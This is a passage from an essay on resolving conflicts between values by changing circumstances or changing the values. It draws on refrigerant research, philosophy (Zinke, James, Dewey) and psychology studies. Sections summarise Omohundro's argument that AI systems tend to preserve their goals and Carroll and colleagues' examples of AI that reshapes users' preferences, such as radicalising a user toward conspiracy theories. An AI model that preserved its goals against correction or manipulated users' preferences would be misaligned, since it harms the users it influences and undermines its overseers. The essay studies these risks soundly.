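Machine learning has produced more candidate refrigerants but no confirmed solution. Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues trained a language model to write molecules as text, rewarding it for those with suitable predicted properties (*Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, 2025). Of the 65,536 molecules it generated, 786 met limits on efficiency, critical temperature, flammability and global warming potential. When they generated about 16 times as many, the number rose only to 894.

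These hundreds of candidates don't refute the earlier search. The flammability limit was close to the boundary between the two most flammable classes of refrigerants, so a molecule could pass and still burn. The researchers excluded two suspicious chemical groups but did not otherwise screen for toxicity or stability, and some of the molecules contain strained rings known to be unstable. They had not yet tested any candidates in a laboratory.

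Some of the most practical progress has come from changing the machines. Lim (2025), in *Researchers Face Challenges Devising a PFAS-Free Future*, reports that Volkswagen, Audi and Škoda had built more than 700,000 cars since 2020 with carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. According to *Speed of Sound Measurements of Binary Mixtures of trans-1,2-Difluoroethylene (R-1132(E)) with Difluoromethane*, engineers are also considering a blend for cars that contains R-1132(E), one of six novel molecules in the 2017 search.

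A further requirement, that refrigerants not break down into persistent chemicals, may rule out some of the newer fluids. R-1234yf, a common replacement for R-134a in cars, has a very low GWP but breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in the environment. *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence* suggests that R-1234yf may now be a larger source of TFA over Europe than R-134a. There is little evidence that TFA is toxic at present levels, though data on its ecological effects are limited. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* cites a study of drinking water sources in Germany in which TFA made up more than 90 percent of the total mass of the 46 related "forever chemicals" measured.

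The European Union is considering restrictions on this whole family of chemicals, known as PFAS. *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (Climate Control News, 2026) reported in September that the EU's chemicals agency expected to give its final opinion by the end of the year, and that carmakers wanted more time to switch. A strict rule could exclude many fluorinated refrigerants that are good for the climate.

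Governments can cut the use of harmful refrigerants before a perfect one exists. Everitt (2026) reports in *European HFC phase-out remains on track* that companies legally placed 2 percent less HFC on the EU market in 2025 than the regulations allowed.

### When a search is worth its cost

A search uses resources that an agent could have spent directly on its values. Suppose the agent's two values require 7 and 6 units in each period, but its budget is only 10, leaving it 3 units short. A project would use 4 units a period for three periods and then raise the budget to 13, just enough for both values.

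During the project, the agent has only 6 units left for its values, so it is 7 units short in each period and 21 short in total. After that it is never short again. Without the project, its total shortfall after n periods is 3n. The two totals are therefore equal after 7 periods, and the total is smaller with the project only after that.

If the project might fail and leave the budget at 10, the agent has to wait longer. With a chance of success p, its expected total shortfall after n periods is

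21 + 3(1 − p)(n − 3).

This equals 3n when n = 3 + 4/p. The project therefore breaks even after 11 periods if its chance of success is one in two, and after 43 if it is one in ten. If no coherent region exists, the agent loses the 12 units it put into the project, however long it waits.

| Periods | No project | Certain success | Even chance (expected) | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
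| 7 | 21 | 21 | 27 | 33 |
| 11 | 33 | 21 | 33 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 21 | 46.5 | 72 |

These totals put the two values on one scale by counting a unit missing from one as equal to a unit missing from the other. Berlin would object to this. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a more comprehensive value settles each choice between conflicting values, and here the total shortfall serves as that value. Okapal argues that her case for this view fails.

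An agent without a common scale for its values can still consider each one separately. In an ordinary period, it can give the first value its full 7 units and leave 3 for the second. During the project, it has only 6 units, so the first value falls short even if the second gets nothing. An agent that must never fall short on the first value is in the same position as the mother who won't spend a night away from her son.

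It may be able to avoid this by going more slowly. If it puts 3 units a period into the project for four periods, it can meet the first value throughout, although nothing goes to the second until the project ends. The total shortfall is then 24, so the slower project makes up for it after 8 periods instead of 7.

### Evidence that the search should stop

The best reason to stop looking for an arrangement that satisfies all the values is a proof that none exists. A man who promised each of his two children more than half of his estate doesn't need to try more ways of dividing it. But the proof applies only to the promises as he made them. If he made them because he wanted both children to be able to buy a home, he may still be able to make that happen.

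A failed search is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a solution if one existed. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a coherent region exists, and that its project will succeed if one does. Before starting, it runs five independent tests that take little effort, and none finds any sign of such a region. If each test had a 30 percent chance of detecting an existing region, the probability that one exists falls to about 14 percent. If each had only a 5 percent chance, the probability is still about 44 percent.

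With 20 periods to plan for, the project is worth starting if p is more than 4/17, or about 24 percent. The agent should therefore give up after failing the more sensitive tests but go ahead after failing the others.

The 2017 screening is strong evidence because it covered a large share of the small molecules that could work and probably would have found a much better fluid if one existed. The small rise from 786 to 894 candidates in the machine-learning search is weaker evidence, because a model that keeps proposing similar molecules will also stop finding new ones. Goldszal and colleagues suggest their method may not be exploring widely enough.

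In deciding whether to continue, the agent should ignore what it has already spent. After two periods of the project, it has spent 8 units that it can't get back and needs to spend 4 more to finish. Success would still save it 3 units in each of the last 17 periods, or 51 in total, so finishing is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than 4/51, about 8 percent. It can therefore make sense to finish a project that would not be worth starting again. However, if the agent expected to see progress by now and has seen none, the chance of success may have fallen below 8 percent.

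The agent should also ask how long a solution is likely to last. The larger budget has to last four periods to recover the 12 units if the project is certain to succeed, and eight if it has an even chance. Refrigerants that seemed to solve one problem have repeatedly caused another, first by damaging the ozone layer, then by warming the climate, and now perhaps through the build-up of TFA. This is a reason to expect less from the next refrigerant, though HFCs were still a great improvement on CFCs.

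An agent can stop one kind of search and continue with others. The 2017 result is a good reason to stop looking for a perfect single fluid for existing air conditioners, but not to stop working on blends or new equipment. The agent may also need to revisit even a thorough search when the evidence changes. By 2020 the list of 27 candidates had grown to 29, and one of the additions, R-1132a, was included because researchers had revised the data on its toxicity.

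## Arguments over which to change first

An agent that has searched thoroughly and found no coherent region has to revise its values or live with the conflict. Before it searches, it can choose whether to try changing its circumstances or its values first. Many people would say we should try to get what we want before trying to stop wanting it, but it is hard to explain why.

### Zinke's two ways to satisfy a preference

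The philosopher Alexandra Zinke raises this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. Someone can increase satisfaction in a "world-directed" way, by changing the facts to fit the preferences, or in a "preference-directed" way, by changing the preferences to fit the facts. Utilitarians usually have the first way in mind. If Ben is starving, they would give him food rather than make him want to die. But under their theory only the amount of satisfaction matters, so they have no reason to favour either way.

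Zinke describes two cases in which she thinks it is right to change a preference. In the first, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice that singing lessons can't fix. Her parents could interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk music. In the second, the honeymoon case, Ann is grown up and wants to go to the mountains, while Ben wants to go to the sea. Zinke therefore rejects "radical" world-directed utilitarianism, which counts only the preferences people already have, and defends a "liberal" version that allows changing either the world or the preferences.

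The suggestion that Ann try punk may not require much change in what she wants. If she mainly wants to perform in front of a crowd, a punk band might accept her with the voice she has.

One objection is that people have preferences about their preferences. Ann, for example, may want nobody to interfere with her dream. Zinke replies that her parents should change that second preference first, so that changing the dream violates nothing. A person could also want nobody to interfere with any of their preferences, including this one. Nobody can change that preference without violating it, but Zinke points out that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the violation. The reply works in utilitarian terms, but most people would probably think that parents who first stopped their daughter from minding had made things worse.

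Zinke worries about a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preference for everything that is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person passionately wants it to be even. Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that everyone is morally obliged to plug in, and to plug in everybody else.

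The machine would also end every conflict between values. All the facts about the actual world are compatible with each other, so people who wanted exactly those facts could not have conflicting preferences, and even Ben would be content while still starving.

Zinke finds this conclusion counterintuitive, even if the machine can only change the content of existing preferences. She suggests adding a rule for choosing between the two ways, the Preference Principle: "Satisfy the actual (intrinsic and ideal) preferences first." We should change the preferences only if that is impossible. Intrinsic preferences are for things people want for their own sake, and ideal preferences are those they would have after thinking clearly with full information. Under this principle, Ann's parents may steer her towards painting, but nobody may put Ben in the machine while there is food to give him.

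Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this principle. Suppose feeding Ben would produce 10 units of satisfaction and the machine would produce 10,000. A theory that counts only satisfaction gives no reason to put the 10 units first. We could object that people should shape their own preferences, or that replacing all of Ben's preferences would threaten his identity, but both objections appeal to something besides satisfaction. She expects most other versions of the principle to have the same problem, including those that allow only deliberate changes or changes the person endorses on reflection. She concludes that preference utilitarianism is at best incomplete.

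The principle also needs a clearer account of what counts as impossible. Ann and Ben could afford both the sea and the mountains if they saved for ten years. On a strict reading, the principle requires them to save up, but most couples would rather compromise and have the honeymoon sooner.

### The argument from present values

Another argument for changing the world first is made from the point of view of the agent making the choice, and it doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Omohundro took this point of view when he argued that an AI system would normally try to preserve its goals.

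1. An agent judges its options by the values it has when it chooses.
2. Those values concern what happens in the world, not whether the agent will be content with it later.
3. If the agent drops or weakens a value, it will do less to satisfy that value in future.
4. So revising a value is a loss, judged by that value.
5. In a coherent region, the agent can satisfy that value and all its others.
6. So, judged by its present values, the agent does better to change the world than to revise its values.

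This explains what is wrong with the machine from Ben's point of view. He wants food, and the machine would only stop him wanting it.

The argument also gives some support to Zinke's principle. If Ann can never be a pop star, keeping the dream won't bring her closer to it, so she loses nothing by that standard if she drops it. She also gains time for things she can have. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the honeymoon, because Ann and Ben could go to the mountains. If she stops wanting to, she may miss the trip.

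The second premise has exceptions. A jealous woman who wishes she were less jealous has a present value that favours revising another. Someone who wants peace of mind above all might even welcome the machine. The first premise describes how agents choose, not how they should. A cruel man who judges by his present values may see no reason to become kinder.

### What each value favours on its own

Another gap in the argument is that giving up a value, though a loss judged by that value, may be a gain judged by the values the agent keeps.

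Suppose the violinist who values playing and time with her family could found a quartet that takes families on tour. If we leave aside the work of setting it up, her options might score as follows.

| Course | Playing | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Found the quartet | 8 | 8 |
| Keep both values and join the local orchestra | 7 | 7 |
| Stop caring about family time and tour alone | 10 | 0 |
| Stop caring about playing and stay at home | 0 | 10 |

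If only one of the two values mattered, whether playing or family time, it would be best for her to stop caring about the other. The quartet comes second in both cases. She could tour alone without giving up either value, but she would miss her family and might come home early, so not missing them would be better for her playing.

The same problem arises if each value only has to reach a minimum. If a score of 7 for playing is good enough, touring alone satisfies that value just as the quartet does. It is also easier, because she doesn't have to find three colleagues and raise money. The philosopher William James observed in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) that the goods a person feels to be most imperative are by nature "cruel to their rivals".

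So changing the world can be a good compromise even if it isn't the first choice by any of the agent's values. The quartet scores higher than the orchestra on both values, and higher than tossing a coin to decide which value to give up, which has an expected score of only 5 on each. But if playing has more than 80 percent of the weight, touring alone has the highest weighted score. The argument from present values therefore works best for an agent whose values have fairly equal weight.

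### How weights come back

Changing the world is attractive partly because it seems to spare the agent from deciding how much each value matters, and sometimes it does. The violinist can choose the quartet over the orchestra without weighing playing against family, because the quartet is better for both.

However, this depends on what she would otherwise do. If she is already touring alone, founding the quartet raises her family score from 0 to 8 but lowers her playing score from 10 to 8, so whether to found it now depends on how much weight each value gets.

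She may also have more than one way to improve on the orchestra. Suppose a music school in her town would create a post that scores 7.5 for playing and 9 for family. The post and the quartet each beat the orchestra on both values, but she can choose only one of them. She should take the post if playing has less than two thirds of the weight, and start the quartet otherwise. She may make this choice without noticing, for example by spending six months looking only for touring work, which already favours playing.

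Costs along the way can have the same effect. Suppose she stays in the orchestra for a year while she sets up the quartet in the evenings, which lowers her family score from 7 to 4 for that year. From the second year on, the quartet gives her 8 for both. Compared with staying in the orchestra, her total gains after n years are

playing: n − 1, family: n − 4.

After more than four years, both totals are higher, so she needs no weights. But if her children will leave home in two years, she gains 1 point of playing and loses 2 of family. The quartet is then worthwhile only if playing has more than two thirds of the weight. Even over a longer period, comparing totals works only if time with her children later can make up for time she missed when they were small.

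### Conflict as evidence about the values

Some values are mistaken. Suppose a landlord values kindness and also thinks he should rent only to people of his own religion. He feels torn whenever a needy family of another faith applies. He could end the conflict by moving his business to a town where everyone shares his religion. That would satisfy both values, but without the conflict he would lose his best chance to notice that the second is a prejudice.

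The philosopher John Dewey thought people should treat their values as open to testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he took a value judgement to be a kind of hypothesis that if you act in a certain way, you will value the consequences. People test it by acting on it. They usually start to reflect only when something blocks their habits, so a conflict is a natural time to reconsider a value.

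In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman finds that ice cream gives her a stomach ache because she is lactose intolerant. She could give it up, take pills or look for a substitute. She chooses lactose-free ice cream because it tastes just as good and the pills would be a nuisance. She has found a better option but also changed her goal, since she now wants a particular kind of ice cream.

In another example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would reach across, but it is narrow at one end and she has bad balance. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She decides that getting to the lake isn't so attractive after all. Dewey thought it irrational to treat a goal as fixed before finding out what achieving it would require and what its consequences would be.

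If he is right, an agent can't always settle its values first and then ask whether to change the world, because it learns what its values are worth partly by investigating how it could satisfy them. This is a good reason to investigate early how it could change the world, but not to commit to doing so before the downsides are clear.

Dewey made a similar point about weights. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may care more about style when he needs one for job interviews. His old weights don't settle the choice, because they were right for different circumstances.

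A critic could reply that none of these people has revised a basic value. The man always wanted a good job, and the woman always cared more about her safety than about seeing a lake. Dewey accepted that people must take some likings for granted while they deliberate, but thought they could examine those likings at another time. His examples are most convincing as cases of people revising their goals in light of other things they value.

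The method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium uses conflict in a similar way. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise either until they fit together. The landlord's wish to help a family conflicts with his principle about religion, so under this method he would reconsider one or the other. If he moves away, he may never face the case that would make him reconsider.

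A single conflict is often weak evidence against a value. Kuran's diner learns nothing about the importance of fair tips from running out of $1 bills. Conflicts that persist in different circumstances are stronger evidence. Suppose a father believes that a good parent must always be available to his children, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this standard is too demanding. Nine out of ten jobs would conflict with the standard if it is too demanding, compared with three out of ten if it isn't.

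After a conflict in one job, the probability that the standard is too demanding rises to about 43 percent. After conflicts in three unrelated jobs, it rises to about 87 percent. When he changes jobs, he is both trying to satisfy his value and testing it. If the conflict recurs in each new job, he has good reason to reconsider what being a good parent requires.

### James and the demands of other people

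Revising a value mainly changes the agent who holds it, while changing the world affects other people too. Suppose a man wants to live in the city centre and sleep with his windows open. He could satisfy both values by persuading the council to close the bars at nine, but the customers would lose their evenings out and some of the staff might lose their jobs.

James thought that if only one thinking being existed, its only moral problem would be to make its own ideals consistent, and any way of settling them would be right. Once there are others, each of their demands creates some obligation simply because they make it, and the only reason not to satisfy a demand is that it conflicts with another.

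The best world James could imagine would satisfy every demand as soon as somebody made it. People could spend their money and still grow rich, or take a holiday and still get ahead with their work. But he thought such a world would need a different kind of space and time. In the actual world, what is possible is "vastly narrower than all that is demanded", so people have to give up part of what they want.

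He advised people to satisfy as many demands as possible, and to prefer the ideals whose success destroys the fewest others. He urged them to look for ways of achieving their own ideals that would also meet "the alien demands", meaning other people's. The man in the city centre could follow this advice by installing better windows and a quiet ventilator. If he insists on open windows, he could ask the bars to move their tables to the other side of the building.

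James saw history as a search for "the more and more inclusive order". He compared social reforms, such as the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, to scientific discoveries. He acknowledged that every improvement sets back somebody's ideals. When slavery ended, slaveholders lost something they wanted, but far more people could live as they wished.

James argued that nobody can work out the best arrangement in advance, so people have to experiment. He thought they should at first favour existing customs, because these have survived a long trial, but remain willing to break rules that have become too narrow. If they make a bad mistake, they will learn of it from "the cries of the wounded". This test works only if the people harmed can complain and others listen; enslaved people, for example, had complained for centuries before the law changed.

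James's principle still requires weights. He held that a desire creates an obligation in proportion to its "amount", so people have to compare the strength of one person's demands with another's. The principle also doesn't fully settle whether to change the world or the values. James described the best act as the one that awakens "the least sum of dissatisfactions", and Zinke's machine would meet that standard by leaving nobody dissatisfied. But his talk of satisfying "alien demands" suggests that he meant the demands people actually make, since otherwise the easiest way to build an inclusive order would be to stop people wanting things.

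### Settling somebody else's conflict

In both of Zinke's cases, one person tries to change what another wants. The helper has to decide whether to serve the values the other person had before the change or the ones they have after it. This problem doesn't arise in the same way for an agent that revises its own values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their mathematical model, a person's state of mind determines how they score each outcome, and the AI can change both that state of mind and the world. If no course of action is best under every set of values the person could come to have, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

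In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI showed them to him, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. He would score the first exposure −100 and each later one 100. If the AI tries to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, and expects to deal with him for more than two rounds, its best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

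The AI could instead judge everything by Bob's initial values, applying the argument from present values on his behalf, and it would then leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it would keep him that way. If he lost interest, it would try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start.

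Judging by initial values doesn't always preserve those values either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to pursue this ambition, but he would hate being a poet once he became one. An AI that judged by his initial values would still make him a poet and keep him at it, although he would then score each further round at −10. An agent pursuing its own present values could make the same mistake, since changing its circumstances may change its values.

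Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have.

| Objective | How the AI judges outcomes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's values at each moment | It may make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the person's values at the end | It can ignore everything the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | By the person's values at the start | It may lock those values in or make the person miserable later |
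| Natural shifts reward | By the values the person would have had at each moment without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve their values further |
| Constrained real-time reward | By values at each moment, but without influencing how they develop | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the person's values at the next step only | It ignores long-term harm and is less capable |
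| Privileged reward | By one set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | By whether every set of values does at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last objective is a strict version of the test that the violinist's quartet passed when she compared it with the orchestra. A course of action π is acceptable only if

EU(π) ≥ EU(doing nothing)

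for every set of values the person could come to have, where EU is the expected total score by those values. Among the acceptable courses, the AI chooses one that it can't improve by one set of values without making it worse by another.

This test needs no weights, but any possible set of values can rule out an option. The values Bob would hold as a conspiracy theorist count even if he never becomes one. In his case, doing nothing is the only option that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

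They also point out that welcome influence can produce the same scores. A child who dislikes piano lessons at first but comes to love them could have exactly the same scores as Bob, yet many parents would be glad that the teacher persisted. An AI can't tell from the scores alone which kind of influence it is dealing with. Carroll and colleagues conclude, as Zinke does, that somebody has to judge which changes in people's values are acceptable. Their examples are very simple and prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would in practice.

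### Inner coherence as a goal for AI

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how the systems do so. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. One of the limits, "inner coherence", concerns conflict between these layers.

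Their example is someone who pursues a higher income to support their family, but whose longer hours begin to harm family life. They suggest that the person may need to revise the goal of earning more so that it serves the family again, while keeping the commitment to the family unchanged. The revision is fairly mild, because the person wanted the money for the family's sake. Changing the world might also work, for example if the employer offered the same pay for shorter hours.

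To make the limit precise, Kanwal and Tran measure how much the layers disagree at each moment, D(t), and require that

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … + γᵀD(T) ≤ ε.

T is the last moment counted, and ε is the total conflict the AI may allow. The discount factor γ is more than 0 and at most 1, and a lower value makes later conflict count for less. Suppose the disagreement is 2 a week for ten weeks and ε is 15. The total is 20 with γ = 1, which is over the limit, but just under 4 with γ = 0.5. Whether the AI may encourage the person to take a demanding job can therefore depend on the values somebody chooses for γ and ε.

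Good and bad ways of reducing conflict can both produce inner coherence. Zinke's machine would easily meet a coherence requirement, since all of a person's preferences would agree afterwards. It would also meet a second limit, that the person endorses what happened when they look back at the end. A third limit is meant to stop the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, but the machine need not affect those beliefs.

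The limit most likely to exclude the machine is "bounded influence", which restricts how far and how fast an AI may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some alternative. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and for an AI tutor it might be a human teacher instead of no teaching. They also warn that comparing with no intervention could be wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change. So this limit, like Zinke's principle, depends on a judgement about which changes in preferences are acceptable.

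Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a starting point and leave open how to identify the layers, measure disagreement or set the limits. Anyone using it to decide an actual case would have to make those choices first.

Their last suggestion is that an AI should put more emphasis on keeping a person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants or when the person's preferences conflict. This is their most useful suggestion for someone helping with another person's conflict. An assistant advising the overworked parent could look for jobs with shorter hours and work out how much money the family needs before encouraging the parent to want less. Ann's parents could take her to a painting class and a punk concert, then let her decide whether she still wants to be a pop star.

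## What studies of people show about changing circumstances and changing goals

Whether Ann would be happier if she gave up her dream of being a pop star is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have studied what happens when people give up goals like hers, and have compared people who avoid temptations with people who try to resist them. Few of these studies involve people whose own values conflict, so they are only indirect evidence about such conflicts.

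### Primary and secondary control

By the early 1980s, many psychologists thought that people who became passive or withdrawn after repeated failures had stopped trying to control what happened to them. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder argued that such people are often seeking control in another way. They distinguished primary control, trying to change the world to fit one's needs, from secondary control, trying to fit in with the world. In their view, people value control so much that they seldom abandon it, and usually switch from one kind to the other.

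They described four forms of secondary control. Ann could use any of them after failing an audition.

| Form | What Ann might do |
|---|---|
| Predictive | Decide that she has no talent, so that the next rejection disappoints her less |
| Illusory | Think of herself as a lucky person, and save her energy for contests that depend on chance |
| Vicarious | Identify with a famous singer and share in her success |
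| Interpretive | Look for a meaning in the failure that helps her accept it |

Ann can do all of these things and still want to be a pop star. So secondary control includes changes in what people believe and how they feel, as well as changes in what they value.

Rothbaum and colleagues expected primary control to bring both satisfying successes and disappointing failures, and secondary control to feel safer. They thought people usually try to change the world first and adapt if that fails, though they admitted the evidence for this order was far from clear-cut. Zinke's Preference Principle has the same order, but Rothbaum and colleagues offered it as a description of what people do. Their ideal was to coordinate the two kinds of control, as people do when they negotiate and compromise.

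Brandtstädter and Renner (1990) drew a distinction closer to the one between changing the world and changing the values. In their terms, people in a crisis can be assimilative, changing their circumstances to suit their preferences, or accommodative, adjusting their preferences to suit their circumstances. Brandtstädter and Rothermund, in *The life course dynamics of goal pursuit and goal adjustment*, treat both as ways of coping with a gap between what a person wants and their actual situation.

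A questionnaire measures the two tendencies on separate scales, Tenacious Goal Pursuit and Flexible Goal Adjustment. The scales are independent, so someone can score high on both. People who scored high on either tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. Among the 890 people aged 34 to 63 whom Brandtstädter and Renner studied, the older ones tended to be less tenacious and more flexible. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference could be between generations rather than an effect of growing older.

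The questionnaire also may not separate the two tendencies well. *The Tenacious Goal Pursuit and Flexible Goal Adjustment Scales*, a study of 517 women aged 30 to 75, found that whether a statement was worded positively or negatively mattered as much as which tendency it was supposed to measure. For example, a woman might disagree that she gives up easily without also agreeing that she persists for a long time. A questionnaire that treats the two answers as equivalent may misjudge how tenacious she is.

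### Giving up a goal and taking up another

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues divide adaptation into two capacities, defined in *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* (2024). Goal disengagement is the tendency to withdraw both effort and commitment from an unattainable goal. Goal reengagement is the tendency to find and pursue other goals. A pianist with an injured hand disengages when she stops trying and hoping to give concerts, and reengages when she takes up teaching. Most researchers measure both capacities with a questionnaire, the Goal Adjustment Scale.

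*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model* (Riddell et al., 2025) combined 235 studies of these two capacities and of flexibility in general. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of people in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one thing falls as the other rises. Ill-being includes depression, anxiety and stress.

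| Tendency | Well-being | Ill-being | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 (11,732) | −0.12 (18,569) | −0.13 (6,039) |
| Reengagement | 0.26 (6,400) | −0.21 (12,617) | 0.10 (3,358) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 (47,005) | −0.27 (29,552) | 0.16 (6,636) |

People who let go of goals easily are slightly less distressed, but no happier. People who readily take up new goals are both happier and less distressed. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people found the same pattern. Well-being correlated at 0.08 with letting go of goals and at 0.19 with taking up new ones.

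These relationships are modest. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58 percent of people who are above average at reengaging are also above average in well-being, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship.

The results for disengagement also vary between studies. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024) reports that people who disengaged more easily had lower self-esteem and fewer positive feelings. Riddell and colleagues found that people who disengaged easily also had slightly more physical and social problems, such as burnout (a correlation of 0.16). Giving up goals may cause such problems, but people in poor health may also have had to give up more goals.

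About 36 percent of the studies followed people over time or were experiments. In these, reengagement correlated at 0.29 with well-being and disengagement at −0.12 with ill-being, about the same as in the full set. Following people over time helps to show what came first, but people who take up new goals may still differ in other ways, such as being more optimistic. Journals also seem to have published positive results more readily than negative ones. Riddell and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

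The benefits of reengagement do not necessarily come from revising one's values. A person can reengage by finding another means to the same higher goal, by adopting a new higher goal, or by settling for a smaller version of the old one. If the pianist mainly wants to perform, she could learn pieces written for one hand. She would still be pursuing the same value, yet she might get the same reengagement score as someone who had stopped wanting to perform.

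New options can also make it easier to give up a goal. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022), a review of research on disengagement, describes an experiment in which people worked on unsolvable anagrams. Those who were optimistic and felt in control of their lives gave up sooner if they had another task to turn to. So Ann's parents may make it easier for her to give up singing by taking her to a painting class, even if they never suggest that she quit.

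Partly giving up a goal may be worse than either pursuing it or giving it up completely. Wrosch and others hold that people suffer if they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it, or if they keep pursuing one they no longer care about. The first case includes the pianist who cancels her concerts but thinks about them every day, and anyone who tolerates a conflict between values and feels guilty about the one they didn't act on. A study that measures only how people feel will count that guilt as a harm and may miss the benefit Marcus saw in it.

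Well-being is also a poor measure of whether giving up a goal was rational, since people who used Zinke's preference adjustment machine would probably report high well-being. If the pianist is happier after she gives up performing, she has a good reason to be glad of the change, but her happiness doesn't show that she had no way to keep performing.

### Avoiding temptation and resisting it

The psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues have studied people who already know which of their conflicting goals they want to follow. Their process model of self-control divides strategies into situational ones, which change what a person will face, and intrapsychic ones, which change how the person responds to it. Someone who wants to eat less meat can choose a vegetarian restaurant, or go to a steakhouse and rely on willpower. The researchers predict that situational strategies work better,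 because they act before the desire has grown strong.

*Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021) describes an experiment in which Duckworth and her colleagues told some students to remove temptations from their surroundings and others to use willpower, and compared both with a control group. Each group had about 50 students. Those who removed temptations reported the most success in meeting their academic goals.

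Larger surveys had similar results. Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022), in *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, asked 5,563 high school students how they got themselves to study for a college admission exam, then surveyed 14,259 more. Strategic self-control predicted better results than willpower did. The researchers had exam scores, which are better evidence than students' own reports of success. But they did not assign the strategies, and students who plan their studying may also have quieter homes or more help.

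Milyavskaya and colleagues found no such advantage in daily life. They sent 197 people short surveys seven times a day for a week and recorded 4,462 desires, such as wanting to sleep or eat something unhealthy. When people tried to resist a desire, leaving the situation and using willpower each multiplied their odds of success by 2.28, which would raise a 40 percent chance to about 60 percent. Using more than one strategy multiplied the odds by 2.74. People did not save leaving for their strongest desires, so that does not explain why it did no better than willpower.

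But this method is likely to underestimate how much people gain by changing their situation early. Keeping no biscuits at home is an earlier and easier step than leaving a room full of them, but a woman who does this may never think about biscuits, so she has no desire to report. The comparison of strategies also leaves out the about 9 percent of reported desires that people couldn't satisfy because they had arranged their surroundings to prevent it.

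A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. For *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, Seffen, König and Dohle (2026) recruited 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat. After a week of eating normally, all the students tried to cut down for three weeks and kept a daily diary. Three of the four groups also received a daily tip, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes or thinking about the harm that meat does. A month later, the students kept the diary for another week.

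| Tips | Students | Reduction per meal during the three weeks | Reduction per meal a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational | 38 | 18.7 g | 21.1 g |
| Intrapsychic | 37 | 14.3 g | 14.5 g |
| Both, on alternate days | 39 | 20.8 g | 24.2 g |
| None | 42 | 16.7 g | 20.2 g |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Situational tips cut meat by an estimated 4.4 grams more per meal than intrapsychic tips over the three weeks, but the plausible range runs from 13 grams more to 4 grams less. The trial may have been too small to detect a real difference, since it had fewer than the 252 students the researchers had hoped for. However, students who received both kinds of tips increased their share of meat-free meals more than those who received only one kind.

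Students with situational tips also felt they had made more progress, and they rated their tips as more helpful, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 2.9. Changing one's surroundings may feel more effective than it is, which raises a doubt about Duckworth's experiment, because it relied on students' own reports of whether they had met their goals. On the other hand, a tip is only advice, and a student who reads that she should choose a vegetarian restaurant may still go where her friends are going, leaving her situation unchanged.

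Seffen and colleagues cite research on students, spending and food that favours situational strategies, but also a meta-analysis on personal finance that found the two kinds of strategy about equally effective. In a well-known experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters reduced procrastination, but the experiment has failed to replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) found that changing the deadlines made almost no difference to how well people performed.

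People with good self-control may benefit from having fewer conflicts. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed reports from 559 people at 32,049 moments in their daily lives. Those with more self-control experienced fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and were more selective about which desires they pursued. Both were associated with greater well-being. People with more self-control may have arranged their lives to avoid conflicts, as Marcus recommends, but they may also have had weaker temptations or easier circumstances.

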